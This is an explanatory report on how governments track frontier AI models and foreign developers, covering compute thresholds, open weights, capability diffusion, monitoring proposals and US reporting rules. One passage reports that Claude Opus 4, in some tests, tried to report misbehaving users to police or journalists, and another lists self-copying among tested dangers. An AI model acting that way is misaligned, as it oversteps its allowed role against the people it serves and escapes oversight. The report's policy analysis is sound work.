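# How governments track the most capable AI models and who is building them abroad

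## What governments need to know about the most capable AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability that any developer has reached so far. The frontier models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can write software, work on hard scientific problems and look for security flaws in computer systems. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Officials who want to regulate these models, or to prepare for their misuse, have three questions to answer:

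- Who is training the largest models, and where?
- Which powerful models can the public already use?
- How fast does an ability that first appears at a leading company reach everyone else?

Governments need to know who trains the largest models so that they know whom to question. They also need to know which models are publicly available so that they can judge what a criminal group could do with them today. With an estimate of how fast capabilities spread, they can set a rough date by which banks, hospitals and laboratories should be ready for criminals with more capable models.

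In the United States, this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST says CAISI's tasks include assessing American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. On its *Artificial intelligence* page, NIST now lists the body as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, including foreign ones.

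### How developers train a large model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text the model outputs for a given input text. Training finds good values for these numbers in two main stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers call the average error the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is a developer's account of its own methods.

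Post-training, the second stage, turns the raw model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a maths problem or a programming job, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants during this stage, and the pretraining loss does not measure any of these gains.

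Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Suppose that each chip managed 10^14 useful operations a second, about a third of its rated maximum. Ninety-five days is about 8.2 million seconds, so the total is

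25,000 × 10^14 × 8.2 million ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Analysts without access to a company's internal data can do the same calculation by estimating the numbers they lack. The result is only as accurate as their guesses about how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently.

### Compute, chips and spending as outward signs

Governments can detect spending and chips before there is a model to test. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much. Compute also has practical advantages for regulators. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, points out that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and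 regulators can compare it across organisations.

Training compute also used to track ability fairly well. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of all training compute, and more pretraining consistently produced a stronger model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats compute as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to notify the regulator. The model might then undergo closer testing, and the results would help decide what precautions it needs.

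The link between training compute and capability has weakened since, mostly because of what developers now do after pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason at length. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

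Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 also suggest that governments can't judge a model's ability from pretraining alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have picked out the weaker model. The companies measure loss on different text, and Anthropic's index scores come from different test set-ups, so the small differences among the Sonnet models deserve less weight than the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

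Better methods also let developers do more with the same number of operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is under five times the GPT-4 figure above, though these models are far more capable than GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.

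In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model to copy its abilities. A rule that counts only the student's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A model can also gain ability after training, when someone connects it to a web browser or gives it tools for running code.

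Chips and spending are even less direct evidence, because a company can use the same hardware to train a model, run experiments or answer customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used just 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so most of the world's AI chips were not building or running those companies' models. A chip's location also doesn't establish who is using it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how Chinese developers have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Anyone mapping data centres would attribute that training to the wrong country. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that American observers of China keep mistaking resources for useful capabilities.

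Compute is still useful for deciding which developers to look at first, but someone has to test a model to learn what it can do. Epoch AI still expects the most capable models to come from the developers who use the most compute.

### Open and closed weights

With a closed-weight model, the parameters stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests to a service. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can also offer different versions to different people. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Mythos only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers of its security product.

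The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, as files that anyone can download, run and modify. "Open" refers only to the weights. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and none came with a full account of its training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

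Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can take them back. The developer can delete the files from its own site, but by then other people will have copies, which work without any contact with the company and receive updates only if their owners install them. Anyone with a copy can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can ask the developer to restrict access, but if it finds one in an open model after release, it can only prepare for the consequences, for example by fixing the software that the model could attack.

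Hardware partly limits who can use a downloaded model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. Few individuals own that many, but states and large companies do, and hosting firms sell access to people who do not.

Developers decide separately for each model whether to publish its weights. Alibaba has published the weights of several models in its Qwen series, but not those of Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November 2026.

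### How abilities travel from leaders to followers

An open release gives everyone a model's abilities at once. Until then, followers have to catch up, which they can do more cheaply than the leaders did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. A developer a few months behind can distil the leaders' models, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, or buy the same training tasks and datasets after the price has fallen. Published research, talk between engineers, theft, and access to American chips through smuggling or foreign cloud services also help.

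A government needs to know how much each route contributes to a foreign competitor's progress, because different measures block different routes. Export controls on chips do not stop a competitor from querying an American model through its public service and training on the replies, a practice called distillation. Estimates made in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones, but how much of the catching up is due to distillation is disputed.

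### Where the information comes from

Most of what governments and the public know about frontier models comes from the developers, who publish test results and descriptions of safeguards but choose what to include. Even METR, which had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, could publish only a limited account of its estimates because of the company's redactions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says that government knows much less than industry, and that briefings are infrequent and tend to leave out awkward details.

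Direct testing depends less on a developer's word. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well it resists misuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Questions also leak into training data, so testers increasingly keep them private, in what are called held-out benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, revised its widely quoted index in October, tests that were private or had hidden answers made up 60% of it, a majority for the first time.

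Outsiders estimate hardware from evidence such as sales, company filings and satellite images. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to two million Nvidia H100s.

Intelligence agencies can learn things that no developer would publish, but outsiders can seldom check the evidence. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". Beijing rejected the accusation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* quotes a China analyst who called the allegations still contested.

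### The main developers at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States. Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, also build frontier models. DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad. It became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model unsettled stock markets by coming close to American systems at a lower cost. Other Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM series. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops Qwen.

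| Developer | Country | A leading recent model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

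ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top US developers have roughly 16 times the AI compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

The most common reference for a model's ability is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category of knowledge and reasoning. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

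The order at the very top depends on the models' settings and on which ranking is used. Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting, where it works longest and costs most. One setting lower, the leaders tie at 62, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The order is different again on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In its general ranking for the last week of November, which IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 eighth. Users' preferences may have little to do with whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software. China's position also varies by task. Its best-placed model came 22nd in that general ranking and ninth in Arena's ranking for building web pages.

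## The 2021 proposal that governments measure AI development

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark worked at Anthropic, a company that governments would be measuring.

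### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed

The 2021 proposal criticised governments for learning about AI products only after companies had put them on the market. Private firms such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition, new editing tools had made fake videos easy to produce, and recommendation systems on sites such as YouTube had raised fears of radicalisation. Officials responded by consulting experts case by case, which was slow and produced no continuous record. Yet the technologies behind these products had been in development for well over a decade, and much of the research was public.

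Whittlestone and Clark use "measurement" for gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and "monitoring" for repeating the measurement over time. Monitoring matters because many useful findings are about change. For example, if AI tools for attacking software improved faster than tools for defending it, a government could put more money into defence.

The 2021 proposal called for governments to monitor two things, the first of which was AI products already in use. It used as a template a 2019 NIST study of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Because developers keep updating their systems, the proposal recommended continuous testing instead of one-time studies.

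Under the proposal, governments would also track abilities still in development. They would count research papers by field and country, follow scores on public benchmarks, and estimate the data, money and compute behind large systems. A security ministry might follow published work on recognising a person across several cameras, identifying a speaker's voice, or attacking software without human direction. It could then see which universities and companies were contributing, and in which countries.

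Many of the paper's examples concern image recognition, and only a few lines cover general-purpose models. Two of its suggestions come closest to what governments want to know today. One is to find out who uses the most training compute. The other is to track how the world's AI talent, data and computing power are divided among organisations, so that officials know whom to regulate.

Government would do the core of this work itself, choosing the questions and keeping the data and search tools, while universities or contractors did specialised parts. Officials who do the measuring know what other officials need, and the state gains staff who understand the technology. A government could fund a team inside an existing agency or, more ambitiously, set up a new department.

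Whittlestone and Clark foresaw six uses for the results. Regulators could check whether products still obeyed the rules after each update. Publishing rankings of, for instance, fairness or energy efficiency would push companies to compete on those qualities. Agreed measures would give impact assessments a common standard, which industry might otherwise write for itself. Governments could also compare their AI sectors with those of other countries, direct research money to neglected fields, and get early warning of risks and opportunities.

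The paper ends by forecasting what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to sell harmful products. Officials would know less and less compared with industry, get unpleasant surprises and legislate in a hurry. Private funders would pay for the missing measurements and shape them to suit commercial interests.

The forecast of hurried lawmaking has held up well. In June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* called the response to ChatGPT "hasty and panicked", although Whittlestone was judging her own prediction. The forecast about private measurement has only partly come true so far. Artificial Analysis is a private company, but nonprofits such as Epoch AI and METR also do much of the measuring.

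### Early warning and the time it buys

The case for monitoring consists of four claims, some stronger than others: that it gives governments time to prepare, helps them write better rules, lets them bargain with rival states, and keeps them from panicking over false alarms.

Early warning has the most evidence behind it. In November 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed that soon after a leading model can do something, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models can reliably do it too. Many of the most important preparations don't involve AI itself. Governments can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, expand their protection against biological attack, or fix gaps in their legal powers. All of this is slow, so they have to start before the ability spreads.

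Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there should be any time to prepare at all. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *b* operations of training compute. The training algorithm turns those operations into a level of performance *p*:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

f_h is how much compute chips deliver per dollar, and f_a is how well algorithms use that compute. Both improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

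Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed image recognition score every nine months. Together, these trends should cut training costs by a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell slightly more than that, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

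As costs fall, more organisations can afford to reach a given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone, including the richest developers, also gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The company that reached the ability first therefore keeps advancing while others reach that ability. Until they do, only a few developers have it, and governments know whom to talk to. Preparation time is the period between an ability first appearing in a controlled model and its becoming available without the same safeguards.

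Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion to train the first model that can reliably break into well-defended computer networks, and the cost of training such a model then falls tenfold a year, to $100 million after one year, $10 million after two and $1 million after three. A second company with a budget of $50 million has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of 20, which takes log 20 ÷ log 10 = 1.3 years, or about 16 months. A small group with $1 million waits three years. By then the leading company, still spending $1 billion, can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

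The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by anywhere from 3 to 60 times a year. If chip prices stay the same, the waiting times are:

| Yearly fall in cost | Company with $50 million | Group with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33 months | 75 months |
| 10-fold | 16 months | 36 months |
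| 60-fold | 9 months | 20 months |

On these estimates, a government would not know whether the second company would catch up in nine months or nearly three years. That uncertainty is a reason to measure how quickly models improve as well as what the latest ones can do.

Followers can also raise their budgets. If the second company in the example doubled its spending every year, it would catch up in 12 months instead of 16. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has the same algorithms and can use only models they trained themselves, and then relax this assumption. Leading companies keep their best methods secret, which lengthens the wait, while distillation shortens it. If the model's weights are published or stolen, the wait ends at once. By 2026, testers could use two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to measure the preparation time for hacking ability directly.

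Watching the richest developers would give no warning in some cases. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A similar specialised system might help someone design a biological weapon without being among the largest training runs. Developers can also fail to notice what their own large models can do until after release.

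Extra time is useful only if a defence can be built. In computer security, the leaders can use their better models to find and repair flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with the help of a somewhat weaker one.

### Rules, bargaining and false alarms

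Better information should lead to better rules, but it goes out of date quickly. In an open letter in early 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Egan and colleagues think a pause would have deprived the United States of major advances to guard against speculative dangers, and that officials who can see what models do can aim restrictions at real dangers.

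US agencies typically need two to three years to make a regulation. In the 180 days that the White House took to produce its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. A rule that is accurate when officials begin drafting it will probably be outdated when it takes effect. Monitoring helps more if the rule refers to a test that officials can update than if it fixes a number in law.

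Whittlestone and Clark said little about bargaining with other states, except that research links between countries could be a starting point for diplomacy. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes a fuller argument about it and asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Neither the United States nor China is likely to hold back for long unless it can see that the other is doing the same.

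Barnett therefore wants governments to track AI progress in other countries, to judge the overall danger and to notice when a rival is close to a dangerous capability. The two powers could also tell each other where their major data centres are and what their internal models can do. The START treaties are a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

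AI is harder to inspect in some respects. Data centres may sit on military sites that no state wants to open, and nobody has yet found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Talking to a rival also carries risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists several, including exposing sensitive information about strategic technology and improving the rival's own systems through joint safety work. Monitoring from outside avoids some of these risks, and a government needs it anyway to check what the other side reports.

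In *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, argued that governments with good intelligence on other countries' AI could avoid racing when there was no need. A state that knows its rival is far from deploying a powerful system has less reason to rush out its own. This works only if the rival is in fact behind and officials trust their information. Officials can learn from public evidence that a foreign model exists, but they can't use it to rule out a secret one.

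Knowing more about a rival may also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the risk of disaster can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. A rough explanation is that a team that knows the race is close also knows that skimping on safety could win it.

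Experimental evidence supports a similar conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), risky moves sped up a player's progress but raised that player's own risk of harm, and players who fell behind tended towards unsafe development. If governments behave similarly, the danger comes from telling a government that it is losing, because it may then develop AI less safely.

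Both set-ups are much simpler than real competition between states, and Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the result holding in more realistic models. Keeping governments ignorant is also risky, because officials who know nothing about a rival may assume the worst. But the objection is a good reason to separate collecting information from publishing it. Publishing a ranking gives whoever is behind a reason to hurry, while a government that learns privately that it is ahead has more freedom to be careful.

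### From public sources to companies' own records

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test AI systems that any customer could buy. They did not ask for privileged access to companies' intellectual property, though they thought industry might share some confidential information about security threats. By 2023 this approach looked inadequate because developers were publishing less. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year without disclosing the model's size, its training compute or how the company had assembled the training data.

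In June 2023 the British government announced that three leading companies would give it early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that this alone would give enough foresight, and proposed a voluntary pilot in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. A developer would send the government a "training run report", ideally at least a month before training began, and send fuller versions during training and before and after release. The report would include:

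- the amount of compute and the expected training time
- the number and type of chips, where they are and who provides them
- the results of every evaluation, including tests of hacking and weapon design.

Companies would have to report only on models that were unusually general or used unusually large amounts of compute. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that the reports might leak to competitors or criminals, and that companies required to share bad test results would have a reason not to run the tests. The government might therefore have to promise limits on how it would use the information, perhaps including some protection from legal liability.

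A month later, the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the organisations that already tracked AI. It found that Epoch AI's database of large models, one of the most systematic, depended on what developers chose to publish and would miss models they had not released. A government, unlike a research group, can require developers to disclose such information. The institute suggested that Britain begin by compiling figures on compute from company accounts, import duties and export controls, and by asking developers to give notice of large training runs.

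Britain had a particular difficulty because companies abroad were building many of the frontier models, and British regulators' powers often stop at the border. The government set up the body that became UK AISI later that year.

A 2024 proposal took its design from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before announcing it. Under the proposed scheme, known as coordinated disclosure, anyone who found a dangerous ability in an AI model would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the report to whoever could reduce the danger, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency if the model could attack power stations. The scheme provides time to respond only while criminals do not know about the ability or cannot get a model that has it.

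Egan and colleagues found that the US government still depended largely on companies' goodwill in November 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly gave government testers early access to their main models, but it was unclear how much Google and xAI shared. Companies could also suffer for being open. Anthropic was criticized when it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had, in some tests, tried to report misbehaving users to the police or journalists, although later tests found that several other leading models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess whether its models could assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because helping could lead to liability and regulation. Egan and colleagues recommended legal protection for employees who report dangers, and a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case voluntary sharing failed.

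Barnett would require developers from the start to tell the government about their models' abilities, their stocks of hardware and any incidents. Barnett also suggests placing permanent inspectors inside AI companies, following the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Gaming, staff and the problem of acting

Companies learn to score well on whatever a government measures. They have the most reason to do so with the public rankings that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, because a high rank would attract customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a developer could even deliberately train a model on the test questions, and the high score might then be a poor guide to how the model performs outside the test.

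Harder benchmarks and held-out benchmarks are partial remedies. By 2021, researchers had already made harder versions of ImageNet, one with pictures that systems tended to get wrong and another with cartoons and sculptures in place of photographs. Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking scores on the original and harder versions together, which would expose a system that recognises bears only in ordinary photographs. Held-out benchmarks, whose test data developers cannot see, make cheating harder still.

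Neither remedy solves the problem of interpreting an honest score. Barnett points out that researchers still cannot reliably translate benchmark results into a level of risk to public safety, so it is hard to say at what score a government should step in.

Governments also struggle to hire people who can do the work. Testing a frontier model takes largely the same skills as building one, and building pays far better. The best-paid post in NIST's 2025 budget request for AI evaluation offered $164,000 a year, while in November 2025 OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a post on its evaluation team. CAISI received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 financial year, and UK AISI was due to receive about $88 million for 2026.

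Egan and colleagues proposed $59.2 million a year for CAISI, about 0.05% of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. They also suggested borrowing experts from universities and government-funded research centres, though outsiders cannot do all of the testing because some of it requires classified information about weapons. Mulani and Whittlestone's three-person team would have cost much less, but it would have relied on reading companies' test results and could have run few tests of its own.

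The hardest objection to answer is that governments may know about a danger and still do nothing. Whittlestone and Clark thought their proposal could easily fail this way, with a government paying for a "measurement body" with no connection to the officials who make decisions. They advised starting with small projects that answered a question some department had asked.

Egan and colleagues cite a much more serious example, the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the US government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but that different agencies held different parts of it. Egan and colleagues want a standing group of security agencies to write plans in advance for which legal powers the government would use if a model crossed a particular threshold. When a warning came, officials would then choose from these plans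 instead of starting to draft them.

Such plans assume that officials will recognise the line when a model reaches it. Barnett doubts this, because nobody knows how to define or measure the point after which it would be too late to restrain AI, and people may recognise that point only in hindsight. Barnett advises taking relatively cheap precautions now, such as keeping track of AI chips, without waiting for test results to justify them.

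## The United States: from compulsory reports on training to voluntary testing

Four months after Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that developers voluntarily report their training runs to the British government, the United States made similar reports compulsory. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from AI developers. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Since then the federal government has relied mainly on testing models that companies agree to share.

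### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One such task is helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

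Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order used training compute as a stand-in until Commerce defined its own criteria. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- any training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from intruders
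- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were kept safe
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the problems they found.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence real events, and models copying themselves.

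Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. "Large" meant machines in a single data centre, joined by a fast network, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. If such a cluster ran at a third of its maximum, it would reach the model threshold in about 35 days:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 ÷ 3) = 3 million seconds.

The order was aimed at the generation of models after GPT-4. OpenAI would not have had to report GPT-4 itself under either threshold. Its training took about a fifth of the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, on chips with less than a tenth of the computing power of a reportable cluster.

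Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal basis for demanding information from private companies. The act lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to make sure that American industry can supply the national defence. It also forbids officials to publish what companies tell them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so the public would have learned little from the reports.

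### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule that would replace this single survey with regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations or any new large cluster that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. For example, a company planning to start training in September would have to say so by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions promptly, it would have the answers by late May, more than three months before training began. For seven quarters afterwards, a company with nothing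 new to report would have to confirm that each quarter.

The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster. It raised the minimum network speed but no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre, so a developer could not avoid the rule by spreading linked machines over several sites.

The reporting duty would apply to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It could cover universities as well as businesses. A foreign company training a model abroad would not have to report.

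BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the work would total 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The estimated number of companies is surprisingly wide-ranging, given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. The survey may not have established which companies were above the thresholds, or BIS may have been deliberately vague to protect confidential answers.

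The law behind the rule required BIS to justify it by the needs of military suppliers. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were starting to use AI, so officials wanted to know whether American companies were building enough suitable models and whether those models were reliable and hard to sabotage. BIS also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use AI to develop weapons. If BIS learned of a dangerous ability early, it could judge whether the country needed to invest in countermeasures or in better protection against theft.

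*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to computing thresholds, and later models have strengthened that objection. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so Anthropic would not have had to report those training runs under this rule. Officials might still have learned something from the reports on clusters, since a company needs a lot of hardware to stay at the frontier even if no single training run crosses the threshold.

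### The proposed cloud rule of January 2024

The government sought information about foreign developers from American cloud companies, which rent computers to customers worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), had two parts with different origins.

The first part of the 2024 proposal would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Trump had ordered Commerce to require this in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Under the proposal, companies would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify the identities of foreign customers.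 For corporate customers, they would also have to identify anyone with substantial control or at least a 25% stake. Commerce could restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a particular country, if it found a pattern of abuse.

The second part, which came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, covered AI training. A US cloud provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model that might help with cyberattacks. BIS left the exact technical criteria for later. Until then, the order's interim criteria covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster in a single data centre.

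The proposal gave several examples of reportable deals. In the simplest, a foreign company contracts to train a qualifying model on an American provider's computers. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. A deal could also become reportable midway, if changes during training gave the provider reason to think that the model would meet the criteria.

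Providers could not avoid the duty by choosing not to find out, because BIS defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability and said it could infer that awareness from a provider's wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider would have 15 days to file its report. The report would give the names of the customer and its owners, how they were paying, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of AI chip, and a description of the security around the trained weights, including any serious breach in the previous four years.

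Many customers buy cloud computing from resellers. American resellers would have the same duties as other providers. A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier, which would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller broke the rules and did not fix the problem after a warning, the supplier would have to stop serving it. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Anyone who wilfully broke the rule could go to prison for up to 20 years.

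If the rule had taken effect, officials might have learned of a foreign training run before it began, and known who was paying for it. But many foreign runs would have gone unreported. A Chinese developer that used its own data centre in China, or rented one from a Malaysian company, would have had no American supplier to report it.

BIS also agreed with commenters that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company should not count as a US provider. A subsidiary that resold its parent's computing power might still have counted as a foreign reseller, but one that ran its own data centres probably would not. This left a serious gap, because Chinese developers have rented much of their foreign computing power in other Asian countries.

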